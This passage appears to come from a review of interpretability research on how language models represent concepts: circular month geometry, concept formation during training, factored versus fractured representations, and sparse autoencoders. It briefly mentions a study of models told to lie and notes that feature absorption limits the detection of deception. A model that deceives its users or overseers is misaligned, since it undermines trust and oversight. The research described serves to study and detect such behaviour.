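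Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from co-occurrence. How often two months appear together depends mainly on the interval between them, whichever months they are. A table of numbers with this symmetry breaks up into waves, and the vector for a month at angle θ becomes

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

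The first two entries trace a circle. The later entries add ripples, which are smaller because the amplitudes fall. For example, if the excess co-occurrence drops by a factor of e over half a year, a₂ is about half of a₁.

The proof applies to word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also match those in large language models. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from the statistics of English Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season. Ordinary number words could not replace these seasonal words.

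*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. The extended theory predicts the sphere on which language models place stars and other celestial objects.

### Curves and hierarchies

Years do not repeat, so the same theory places them along an open, rippled curve. The difference-vector version fails here because the step from 1900 to 1910 points in a different direction from the step from 1950 to 1960. The linear-readout version still holds because a probe can combine the waves to approximate a straight line, and each wave it includes reduces the error. The same argument applies to latitude and longitude.

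The ripples make neighbouring values easier to tell apart. These values are hard to distinguish along a straight line, but giving each one its own dimension would use up the space. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model tracks quantities to decide where to break a line of text, a rippled curve is the best compromise between these two arrangements. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley argue in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) that cosine similarity can then encode how closely two values are related, as measured by the shortest path along the curve.

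Moving a representation along one of these curves can also change the model's output smoothly, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports from steering experiments on tasks such as naming colours and describing temperatures. But the shape alone doesn't show how the model computes with it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model has a circle of months, but it answers by adding 6 and 8 with the same base-10 mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, then mapping 14 to February, rather than by rotating August 180 degrees around the circle. GPT-2 also has such circles, although it does badly at these questions.

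Hierarchies raise another problem, since "animal" has no natural opposite to subtract. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues give each category its own vector. The kinds of animal then form the corners of a solid shape, and the step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". They found this pattern for more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models.

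*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Any four points that don't share a plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so finding one is little evidence of how a model represents animals. The evidence for the geometry of hierarchies is therefore weaker than the evidence for the circles, and Karkada and colleagues note that their theory does not explain that geometry.

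### From lines to small subspaces

Nobody has reliably counted how many concepts need more than one direction. The best indication comes from *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which used a method that can detect curved structure in language models. Most of the components it found were close to one-dimensional, with a long tail of more complicated ones. The dominant concepts were often roughly linear but surrounded by nonlinear geometry.

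The months are a counterexample to the claim that every concept is a single direction. They fit a broader version of the hypothesis, in which a concept may occupy a small subspace, because the circle lies in a plane and an invertible matrix maps planes to planes. Recent work has largely moved to this version. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, mainly uses flat subspaces of any dimension and treats lines as a special case. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) goes further and describes a representation as a sum of points from several nearly perpendicular manifolds, only some of which are straight rays. A concept's subspace can also change from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that the direction separating true from false statements rotates across layers when a model follows an instruction to lie.

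The broader version is easier to satisfy, so it needs stricter tests. Any twelve vectors fit in a flat subspace of at most eleven dimensions, so the months are informative only because two dimensions capture so much of their arrangement. Some points in the plane also don't represent anything. Steering in a straight line from January to July passes through the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month, while steering around the circle passes through the months in between.

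## How concepts form during training

A trained language model represents the months of the year in a circle, although no step of gradient descent is specific to months. How such structure forms is easiest to follow in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

### Strong regularities come first

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a network that receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties, such as flying. Its units are *linear*, meaning they add up their weighted inputs and pass the sum on unchanged. Two layers of weights in such a network can compute only what one layer can, but they learn differently.

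The theory represents the training data as a table of how strongly each item is associated with each property. A *singular value decomposition* splits the table into *modes*. Each mode pairs a pattern over items with a pattern over properties, and its *singular value* s measures the strength of the pairing. For example, one mode pairs the contrast between animals and plants with the contrast between moving and having roots.

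Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode so far. The mode passes through both layers, so the size of a training step in one layer depends on how much of the mode the other layer already carries. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the initial weights are small, this gives

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where t is training time and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate rises. Growth is slow while a is tiny, then rapid, and it stops at a = s. A mode that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of its full strength after about

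t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

so a mode that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long.

Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Let the two animals share four properties and the two plants share four others, and give each item one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Apart from a common scale, which only changes the unit of time, the contrast between animals and plants then has a strength of 3 and the contrast between canary and salmon has a strength of 1. With ε = 0.001, the formulas give:

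| Distinction | Strength s | Time to learn | Share learned at t = 2τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or plant | 3 | 2.7τ | 98% |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 6.9τ | 5% |

At t = 2τ the network has almost finished separating animals from plants but barely separates the two animals. Its score for "can fly" is 0.52 for the canary and 0.47 for the salmon, when the correct values are 1 and 0. The salmon's score starts near 0 and later returns to 0, so the error for the salmon rises and then falls. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones.

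A network with a single layer of weights has no such stage. Each of its modes follows τ db/dt = s − b, where b is the mode's learned strength and s is its final strength. The network therefore learns all modes at the same relative rate, reaching 86% of each at t = 2τ, and the salmon's score for flying stays at 0. The order of learning comes from depth and does not require nonlinear units.

Networks usually learn broad distinctions first because these involve many items and properties. Saxe and colleagues generated data by passing properties down a branching tree with occasional mutations, and found that the modes matched the branches and that broader branches had stronger modes. Breadth matters only because it affects strength, which determines the order of learning. If categories at an intermediate level differ sharply enough from one another, the distinctions between them are the strongest,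 and the network learns them first. This may be why people learn names like "bird" faster than "animal" or "robin".

The theory also predicts which properties of a representation should stay the same when a network is retrained from a different seed. A network's predictions determine its representation only up to an invertible matrix, but small initial weights reduce the possible differences to approximately a rotation. Two seeds would then give the four items nearly the same distances and angles, but the direction separating animals from plants would differ between runs. The theory is only a guide to real networks, which have nonlinear units and correlated inputs. Still, it reproduces the stages in an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

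### Following features through training

To find the order in which concepts form in language models, researchers compare *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. They break each checkpoint's activations into features with dictionary methods such as the sparse autoencoder, but they must then match features across checkpoints. A *crosscoder* avoids much of this matching by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. Each feature keeps its identity across checkpoints, though its direction and size can change.

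Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one particular point in training, while more complex ones appear later. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the features behind subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after a plural subject. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. They then measured how each feature's effect on the task was divided among three checkpoints:

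| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The singular noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The early features in these examples respond to particular words or pieces of words, and the later ones to grammatical categories. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models progressively build more general concepts. This is compatible with learning "animal" before "canary", where the more general concept comes first, if the strength of a regularity decides when it is learned. A common word ending can be a stronger and simpler regularity than a grammatical category. The linear theory also does not cover features that a network has to build out of other features.

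In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, agreement accuracy mostly stopped improving after about 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion tokens.

To find features that last, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same text. New features appeared about 40 times more slowly after the first 1% of training. Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start. Most of these already existed at step 1,000 of 143,000, when the smaller model still predicted text poorly. Features active in many contexts were far more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features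 at step 1,000 lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

The lasting features mattered to the models' predictions. The smaller model's final loss was about 2.9, and removing all 51 lasting features raised it by 0.90. Removing a similar number of equally general features that had not lasted raised it by 0.57, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where removing the lasting features raised the loss by 0.52, compared with 0.14 for the others. But much of the effect came from features that mark the boundaries of bytes, which are closer to low-level text processing than to concepts such as "plural".

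Stecher and colleagues also found that a feature can keep activating on the same inputs during training while its direction changes almost completely. By step 1,000, the inputs that activated a lasting feature were largely settled, but the feature's direction was still close to random relative to its final direction. When the researchers put the early directions into the final model's dictionary, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features.

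Matching separate dictionaries can exaggerate how often features appear and vanish, because dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints. The paper also shows that dating a concept by a model's answers can place it too late. At training step 1,000, the one-billion-parameter Pythia model preferred "is" to "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Given the same last-layer representation, the finished model's output layer preferred "are". The representation already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the early output layer could not yet use it to choose the right verb.

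In the Pythia models, the output layer reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, which is when many reported abilities seem to emerge. To test whether the output layer was the reason correct answers lagged behind the representation, He and colleagues trained small models that differed in how fast the output layer learned. A faster output layer shortened the lag and hardly changed the final loss. They trained only one model per setting, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

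Learning one part of a mechanism before the rest can temporarily make a model worse at a task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a period in which language models scored below chance on a task involving names because they had learned to copy a repeated name, but the computation that later suppresses the wrong copy was still weak. Little evidence of this stage remains in the finished model.

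### Why many tasks favour shared factors

Psychologists regard dogs as a more coherent category than blue things, because dogs have many properties in common and blue things have little in common besides their colour. Saxe and colleagues give coherence a formula. If a category contains K₀ of N₀ items and K₁ of N₁ properties, its coherence is

C = R · K₀K₁ / √(N₀N₁)

where R measures how much more often the category's properties occur inside it than outside. Their network does not learn a category with C below 1 at all. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and R = 1, a category with 40 items and 40 properties has C = 1.26, so the network learns it. One with 30 of each has C = 0.71 and is lost in the noise.

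Colour scores poorly on this measure if it affects only one or two outputs, but better if many outputs depend on it, as when a network has to perform many tasks that involve colour. We can use the linear theory to see how learning many tasks affects the hidden layer. Let x₁ be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let x₂ be 1 for a circle and −1 for a square, with all four combinations equally common.

- With one task, whose correct score is x₁ + x₂, the network learns a single mode. A red square and a blue circle both score 0, and the hidden layer puts them at the same point.
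- With two tasks, 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂, the hidden layer separates all four images. The directions for colour and shape are 60 degrees apart.
- Adding 2x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − 2x₂ puts the two directions at right angles.

In general, the angle between the colour and shape directions approaches 90 degrees as the number of tasks grows, if the tasks weight colour and shape independently and with both signs. None of these tasks depends on a particular pairing, such as "red circle or blue square", so the network doesn't need to represent pairings. Colour then has the same direction for circles and squares, and a new task can use that direction immediately. If some tasks did depend on pairings, the hidden layer would represent those too, so the benefit depends on what the tasks have in common as well as on their number.

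Johnston and Fusi, whose example of coloured berries appeared earlier, found the same tendency in nonlinear networks. Networks trained on several tasks developed representations in which a readout fitted on some conditions also worked on others. These representations also made it possible to learn new tasks from few examples.

### Five hidden processes in one stream of tokens

Predicting the next token resembles doing many tasks at once, because the model has to estimate from the context how likely each possible token is. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether this is enough to make a transformer separate the parts of a process. They ran five small random processes in parallel. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five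 symbols became a single token with an arbitrary number, which gave 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. A token's number therefore didn't indicate which symbols it stood for or how many there were.

To predict well, the model must track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden state of each process. Each state has three dimensions, but normalisation removes one, so two numbers per process are enough. A *factored* representation, which tracks the processes separately, therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a *joint* representation, which tracks every combination of states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

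The trained transformer closely matched the factored prediction. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. A larger model with 480 dimensions, enough for the joint representation, gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the outcome. Shai and colleagues also varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed. The subspaces used by the five processes had 14 dimensions in total and together spanned 12, so they were nearly at right angles. The separation was already visible in the vectors the model assigns to individual tokens before any further processing.

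The model can separate the processes even when they are not fully independent. It did so when Shai and colleagues arranged them in a chain, with each process depending on those before it. A factored representation provably loses no information if, once a token is known, the estimate for each process can be updated separately.

Noise breaks this condition. Suppose a message about two hidden coins is correct half the time and completely random otherwise. After the message "heads, heads", each coin has a 75% chance of being heads. Multiplying these chances gives a 56% chance that both are heads, but the true figure is 62.5%, because if the message is right about one coin, it is probably right about the other. Separate estimates for each coin can't express this connection.

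In the noisy version of the experiment, random tokens replaced some of the real ones. The models still collapsed to about ten dimensions at first, within a few hundred training steps. With little noise, they stayed close to the factored form throughout training. With more noise, they gradually added dimensions and recovered the missing information. Gradient descent reached the separate factors before the more accurate joint solution. This order resembles the one in the linear theory, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

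These results go beyond what accurate prediction requires, since predictions alone do not determine the angles. They also don't contradict the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, because the model learned from sequences instead of unrelated examples. The main limitation is that the data actually consisted of five parts. Shai and colleagues expect stronger pressure to factor in large models, which have far more to represent than they have dimensions, but they did not test a large model. Simpler recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently.

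### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient descent often produces poorly structured representations. The paper calls a representation *fractured* if it handles one concept through several disconnected pieces, and *entangled* if changing one thing also changes others that should be independent. A model with a fractured concept of addition might have one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples.

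Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the image shows the network's output for every possible input. Each unit's activity across all the pixels also forms an image, which makes the whole computation visible.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor chose from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variants by changing the weights and sometimes adding units or connections. Users had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in standard layers without changing its output. They then gave a network with the same layers new random weights and used gradient descent to train it on the finished picture.

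The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their internal units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually broke the symmetry and distorted the image in no recognisably meaningful way. They found the same contrast for images of a butterfly and an apple, and when the trained networks used standard units.

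Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network might contain the same features in a rotated form, which would make individual units look disordered. They examined other directions in the activations and changed many weights at once in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone describes the units. The trained network's skull image still fell apart, while the evolved network's kept varying in meaningful ways.

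They think the order of discovery explains the difference. Symmetry appeared early in the skull's ancestry, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the final image and learned the two halves separately. The fixed target, rather than gradient descent itself, may be responsible. In a 2011 experiment that they cite, researchers gave the same kind of evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced much more bloated networks than the originals.

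### From one image to large models

A language model learns from far more varied data than the skull network, which learns to draw only one picture and so cannot reuse a unit for symmetry on other faces. The skull network's training conditions are the opposite of those that favour shared factors in the linear theory. Kumar and colleagues raise this point and ask what would happen with trillions of skulls, but they did not run the experiment.

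The weight test also favours the evolved network, because Picbreeder made new images by altering weights and people kept the ones they liked. The surviving lines therefore tended to be those in which altered weights gave attractive images. Gradient descent did not select for this property. The test shows that the trained network would be a poor starting point for drawing related skulls by making small changes to its weights, which is a narrower claim than that it lacks reusable concepts.

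For large models, the evidence is mainly behavioural. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator built on GPT-4o could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not an ape's. Such failures suggest that a skill isn't fully general, but they don't prove that the model contains two separate mechanisms, since a single mechanism could fail when an unusual object interferes with its input. There is also evidence that large models share mechanisms across tasks. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses its ordinary addition mechanism for questions about months.

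Shai and colleagues present their results as a reason for optimism, but the two studies measure different things. Shai and colleagues looked at where information lies in the activations, while Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at how units and weights construct the output. A network could keep colour and shape in perpendicular subspaces and still compute each through many separate special cases. The data also differ. In the five-process experiment, each state of one process occurs with many states of the others, which gives the model repeated evidence that the processes are separate.

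Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, agrees with Kumar and colleagues, arguing on theoretical grounds and without experiments that training for accurate prediction puts little pressure on a network to keep its mechanisms separate. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, returned to the Picbreeder images and found that the outcome depends on the network's design. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, gradient descent produced some symmetric units. They also repeatedly removed duplicate units from a fully connected network, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular features. This worked best at a particular depth for each image.

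Do and colleagues scored each network by the share of its weights they could change without making the picture unrecognisable to an AI judge. At the same number of weights, networks produced by three standard pruning methods scored 0, while those produced by their own method scored above 0. The score is an imperfect measure of reusable parts because it also counts weights that have no effect. But the results show that gradient descent doesn't always produce the disorder found in the original skull experiment.

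### Training for regular representations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried a more direct remedy by adding a second goal to training:

total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

The second loss term comes from a small autoencoder, called a *unified factored organizer*, which compresses the main network's activations into a few numbers and then reconstructs the activations from those numbers. The main network therefore gets a lower loss if its activations follow patterns simple enough to compress, and λ sets how much this term counts. Rescaling the activations before compression prevents the network from lowering the reconstruction error just by making them smaller.

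The autoencoder trains only on the activations it already rebuilds best, so the main network has to change the others to make them easier to rebuild. If the autoencoder learned to rebuild every irregular pattern, the pressure on the main network would disappear. On the Picbreeder butterfly, this method produced many more symmetric units than ordinary gradient descent. The results varied with the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

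A second experiment tested whether more regular representations help networks solve new problems. Sheppard and colleagues trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Networks often solve the training problems long before they can solve the other half, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. With weight decay alone, the typical network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the new method. Without weight decay, the new method cut the typical number from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, although two of its eight runs did not reach 99% within 4 million steps.

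Part of the gain may come from compression alone, because an autoencoder with fixed random weights also sped up learning two- to threefold in some versions. The comparison counts training steps, and each step takes more computation with the extra network. The tests cover only small networks and two narrow tasks, so they do not show that the method would improve a language model.

Sheppard and colleagues suggest that large models may have regular representations of well-covered subjects and fractured ones where data are scarce. The circles and curves that represent months and colours fit the first claim. The second is hard to test because developers tend to add training data wherever they learn of a failure, which can remove the visible mistake without unifying the mechanism behind it.

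Low error, even on every possible input, does not show that a network has formed good concepts. In the division task, testing on new problems can reveal that a network solves every training problem but almost none of the others. Such testing can't distinguish the two skull networks, because they give practically the same colour at every pixel and there are no new inputs left to test. Only their units and weights show that one reuses the same parts for both halves of the face and the other does not.

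## Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

Kumar and colleagues could judge the skull networks by eye. A language model can't be judged this way, and most of its units respond to several unrelated things. A linear probe can find a concept's direction, but only after a researcher has thought of the concept and labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders search for directions without labels. The method is based on the idea that a network stores many features in superposition but activates only a few at a time.

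### Three features in a plane

Suppose three features have directions a₁, a₂ and a₃, which are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The representation h is the sum of the active features' directions, and a later layer reads feature i by computing aᵢ·h. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and cos 120° = −0.5 with each of the others.

| Active features | h | Readings | After replacing negatives with zero |
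|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | a₁ + a₂ = −a₃ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the threshold at zero removes all the interference. When two are active, each comes out at half strength. Three cancel out, so the network can't distinguish three active features from none.

Fitting three features into two dimensions this way reduces error only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each is on with probability p, independently of the others. The network could instead give two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, which has an average squared error of p(1 − p). The triangle's error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³, which is lower when p is below 1/3 and higher when p is between 1/3 and 1. At p = 0.05 the triangle's error is 0.004, against 0.048 for the alternative, while at p =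 0.5 it is 0.56 against 0.25. Sparsity helps because the large errors occur only when several rare features are on at once. The threshold matters too, since without it the triangle's error at p = 0.05 would be 0.079, and dropping a feature would be better.

Small networks can store more features than they have dimensions when each feature is usually absent. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

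They also measured how much of a dimension each feature takes up. If wᵢ is feature i's direction and ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, its share is

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

In the triangle, each share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three shares add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, the shares also added up to about the number of available dimensions.

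In the toy networks, features that tend to occur together ended up at right angles where there was room, and features that exclude each other ended up in opposite directions. By this rule, "red" and "circle" should get perpendicular directions, while "red" and "blue" can point in opposite directions along the same line. Elhage and colleagues warn that the polygons the features formed may be partly specific to their toy networks.

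### How many features fit

High-dimensional layers have room for far more features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features if at most k are active at once. Earlier work in *compressed sensing*, a branch of mathematics, had shown that roughly k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. But recovering the active features then requires searching for the combination with the smallest total activation that reproduces h, which a single unit cannot do because it can only compute a weighted sum.

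Garg and colleagues proved that when features are read with weighted sums, about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features with k active at once, and that the number needed cannot be much below k². If each pair of features overlaps by at most ε/k, then k active features disturb a reading by at most ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k². Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, while doubling the number of stored features adds only a little. Adding a constant and a threshold to the readout hardly changes this.

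The proof also shows that a feature may have separate directions for storage and reading. Two features' storage directions can overlap heavily as long as each feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the other's storage direction.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder also uses separate directions for reading and writing. Given a representation h, it computes a list of F activations z and rebuilds h from them:

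z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of W_enc reads one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The number of features F is usually several times the number of dimensions. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes large activations, so the autoencoder learns to describe each h with few features. Designers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations, without changing the reconstruction. The *TopK* version drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

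To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. They then test whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats a concept as a set of inputs, while the usual theory treats it as a direction.

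A ReLU feature in a sparse autoencoder is active only on one side of a flat boundary, which provably limits the sets of representations that features can pick out. If representations of dogs are surrounded by those of other animals, no single feature can isolate the dogs, but several features can if all of them must be active. No such group can isolate the other animals, because any region it defines that contains them also contains the dogs in the middle. Adding features therefore cannot fix every mismatch between a dictionary and human categories.

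### Splitting and absorption

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one broad feature is often replaced by several narrow ones. They call this *feature splitting*. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple case in the language model Gemma-2-2B, where one feature responded to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with "L". This split is fairly harmless, since anyone who wants a feature for the letter can combine the two.

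*Absorption* is harder to notice. In an early layer of the same model, one feature seemed to mark words that start with S, but it was not active on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a component for starting with S. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. When they first took the starts-with-S component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature had no significant effect. So the model still represented the first letter of "short", even though the feature that appeared to track words starting with S missed it.

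This lowers the loss. Let s and t be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short", both present with strength 1. Describing the word with both features adds 2α to the loss. A single feature with direction (s + t)/√2 and activation √2 reconstructs the same vector and adds only 1.41α. The combined feature can replace the two without error because "short" always starts with S.

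Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption using artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the other two. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the model has not recognised the concept, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use features to detect bias or deception.

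### Retraining only the autoencoder

If the features are properties of the language model, they should reappear when researchers train a second autoencoder with a different random seed on the same activations. This is a narrower test than retraining the language model, because only the autoencoder changes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the reading directions and once using the writing directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 30% of the 131,072 features were shared for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% of 32,768 for the much smaller Pythia-160M.

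A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so shared features need not be identical. But 0.7 is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine of about 0.14.

Some of the features without a partner had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the space of activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

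In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues asked what distinguishes the features that return. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of which could be active at once. They counted a feature as returning in another run if any writing direction in that run's dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. The average feature returned in about 75% of the other runs, but the rate varied widely, with 52% of features returning in at least 95% of runs and 10% in at most 5%.

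Stable features, the ones that returned, were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. Of the 64 features active on a typical token, about 38 were stable and only 3 were unstable. To allow for this difference when testing how much each kind mattered, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to both the accuracy of the copy and the model's next-word predictions. Stable features also tended to be more abstract. The word "substring" appeared in automatic descriptions of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones.

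The directions of the unstable features filled a smaller part of the space than those of the stable ones, and that part closely matched between runs, so the unstable features were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it up differently in each run, so a typical feature in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

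In GPT-2, however, the region for unstable features has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Two unrelated regions of that size would overlap a good deal, so the match is weaker evidence than it is for a plane. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on the others, which is better evidence that the region is real. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

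### Sparsity, training length and crowding

An autoencoder's sparsity level strongly affects how many of its features reappear across training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three runs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m, with 8,192 features per dictionary. The share of features with a match in both other runs was 64% with 64 features active at once, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of the features never became active on any input, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same trend in GPT-2 over a narrower range. This is probably because a tighter limit on active features leaves fewer ways to divide an activation into parts that reconstruct it equally well.

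The way sparsity is enforced also affects stability. In the GPT-2 study, only 0.3% of features were unstable in autoencoders with the older penalty on total activity, but these autoencoders captured 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided some of this trade-off by pooling features from many runs, building a new dictionary from those that recurred most often and training it briefly. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reproduced the activations about as well.

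Longer training also increases the share of stable features. In the Pythia-70m runs with 64 active features, Lim and colleagues excluded features that matched in only one of the other two runs. Among the rest, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after 1 billion. But more training does not seem to eliminate unstable features, since their share in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

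Sparse autoencoders need much less data to preserve a model's predictions than to learn repeatable features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the full one, but only 2% of its features passed Paulo and Belrose's test for a match. With 50 million tokens, 29% passed. The paper also proves that a dictionary trained on a sample will approach the full one as the sample grows, provided that training finds one of the best solutions and that all the best solutions contain the same features, which more data cannot ensure.

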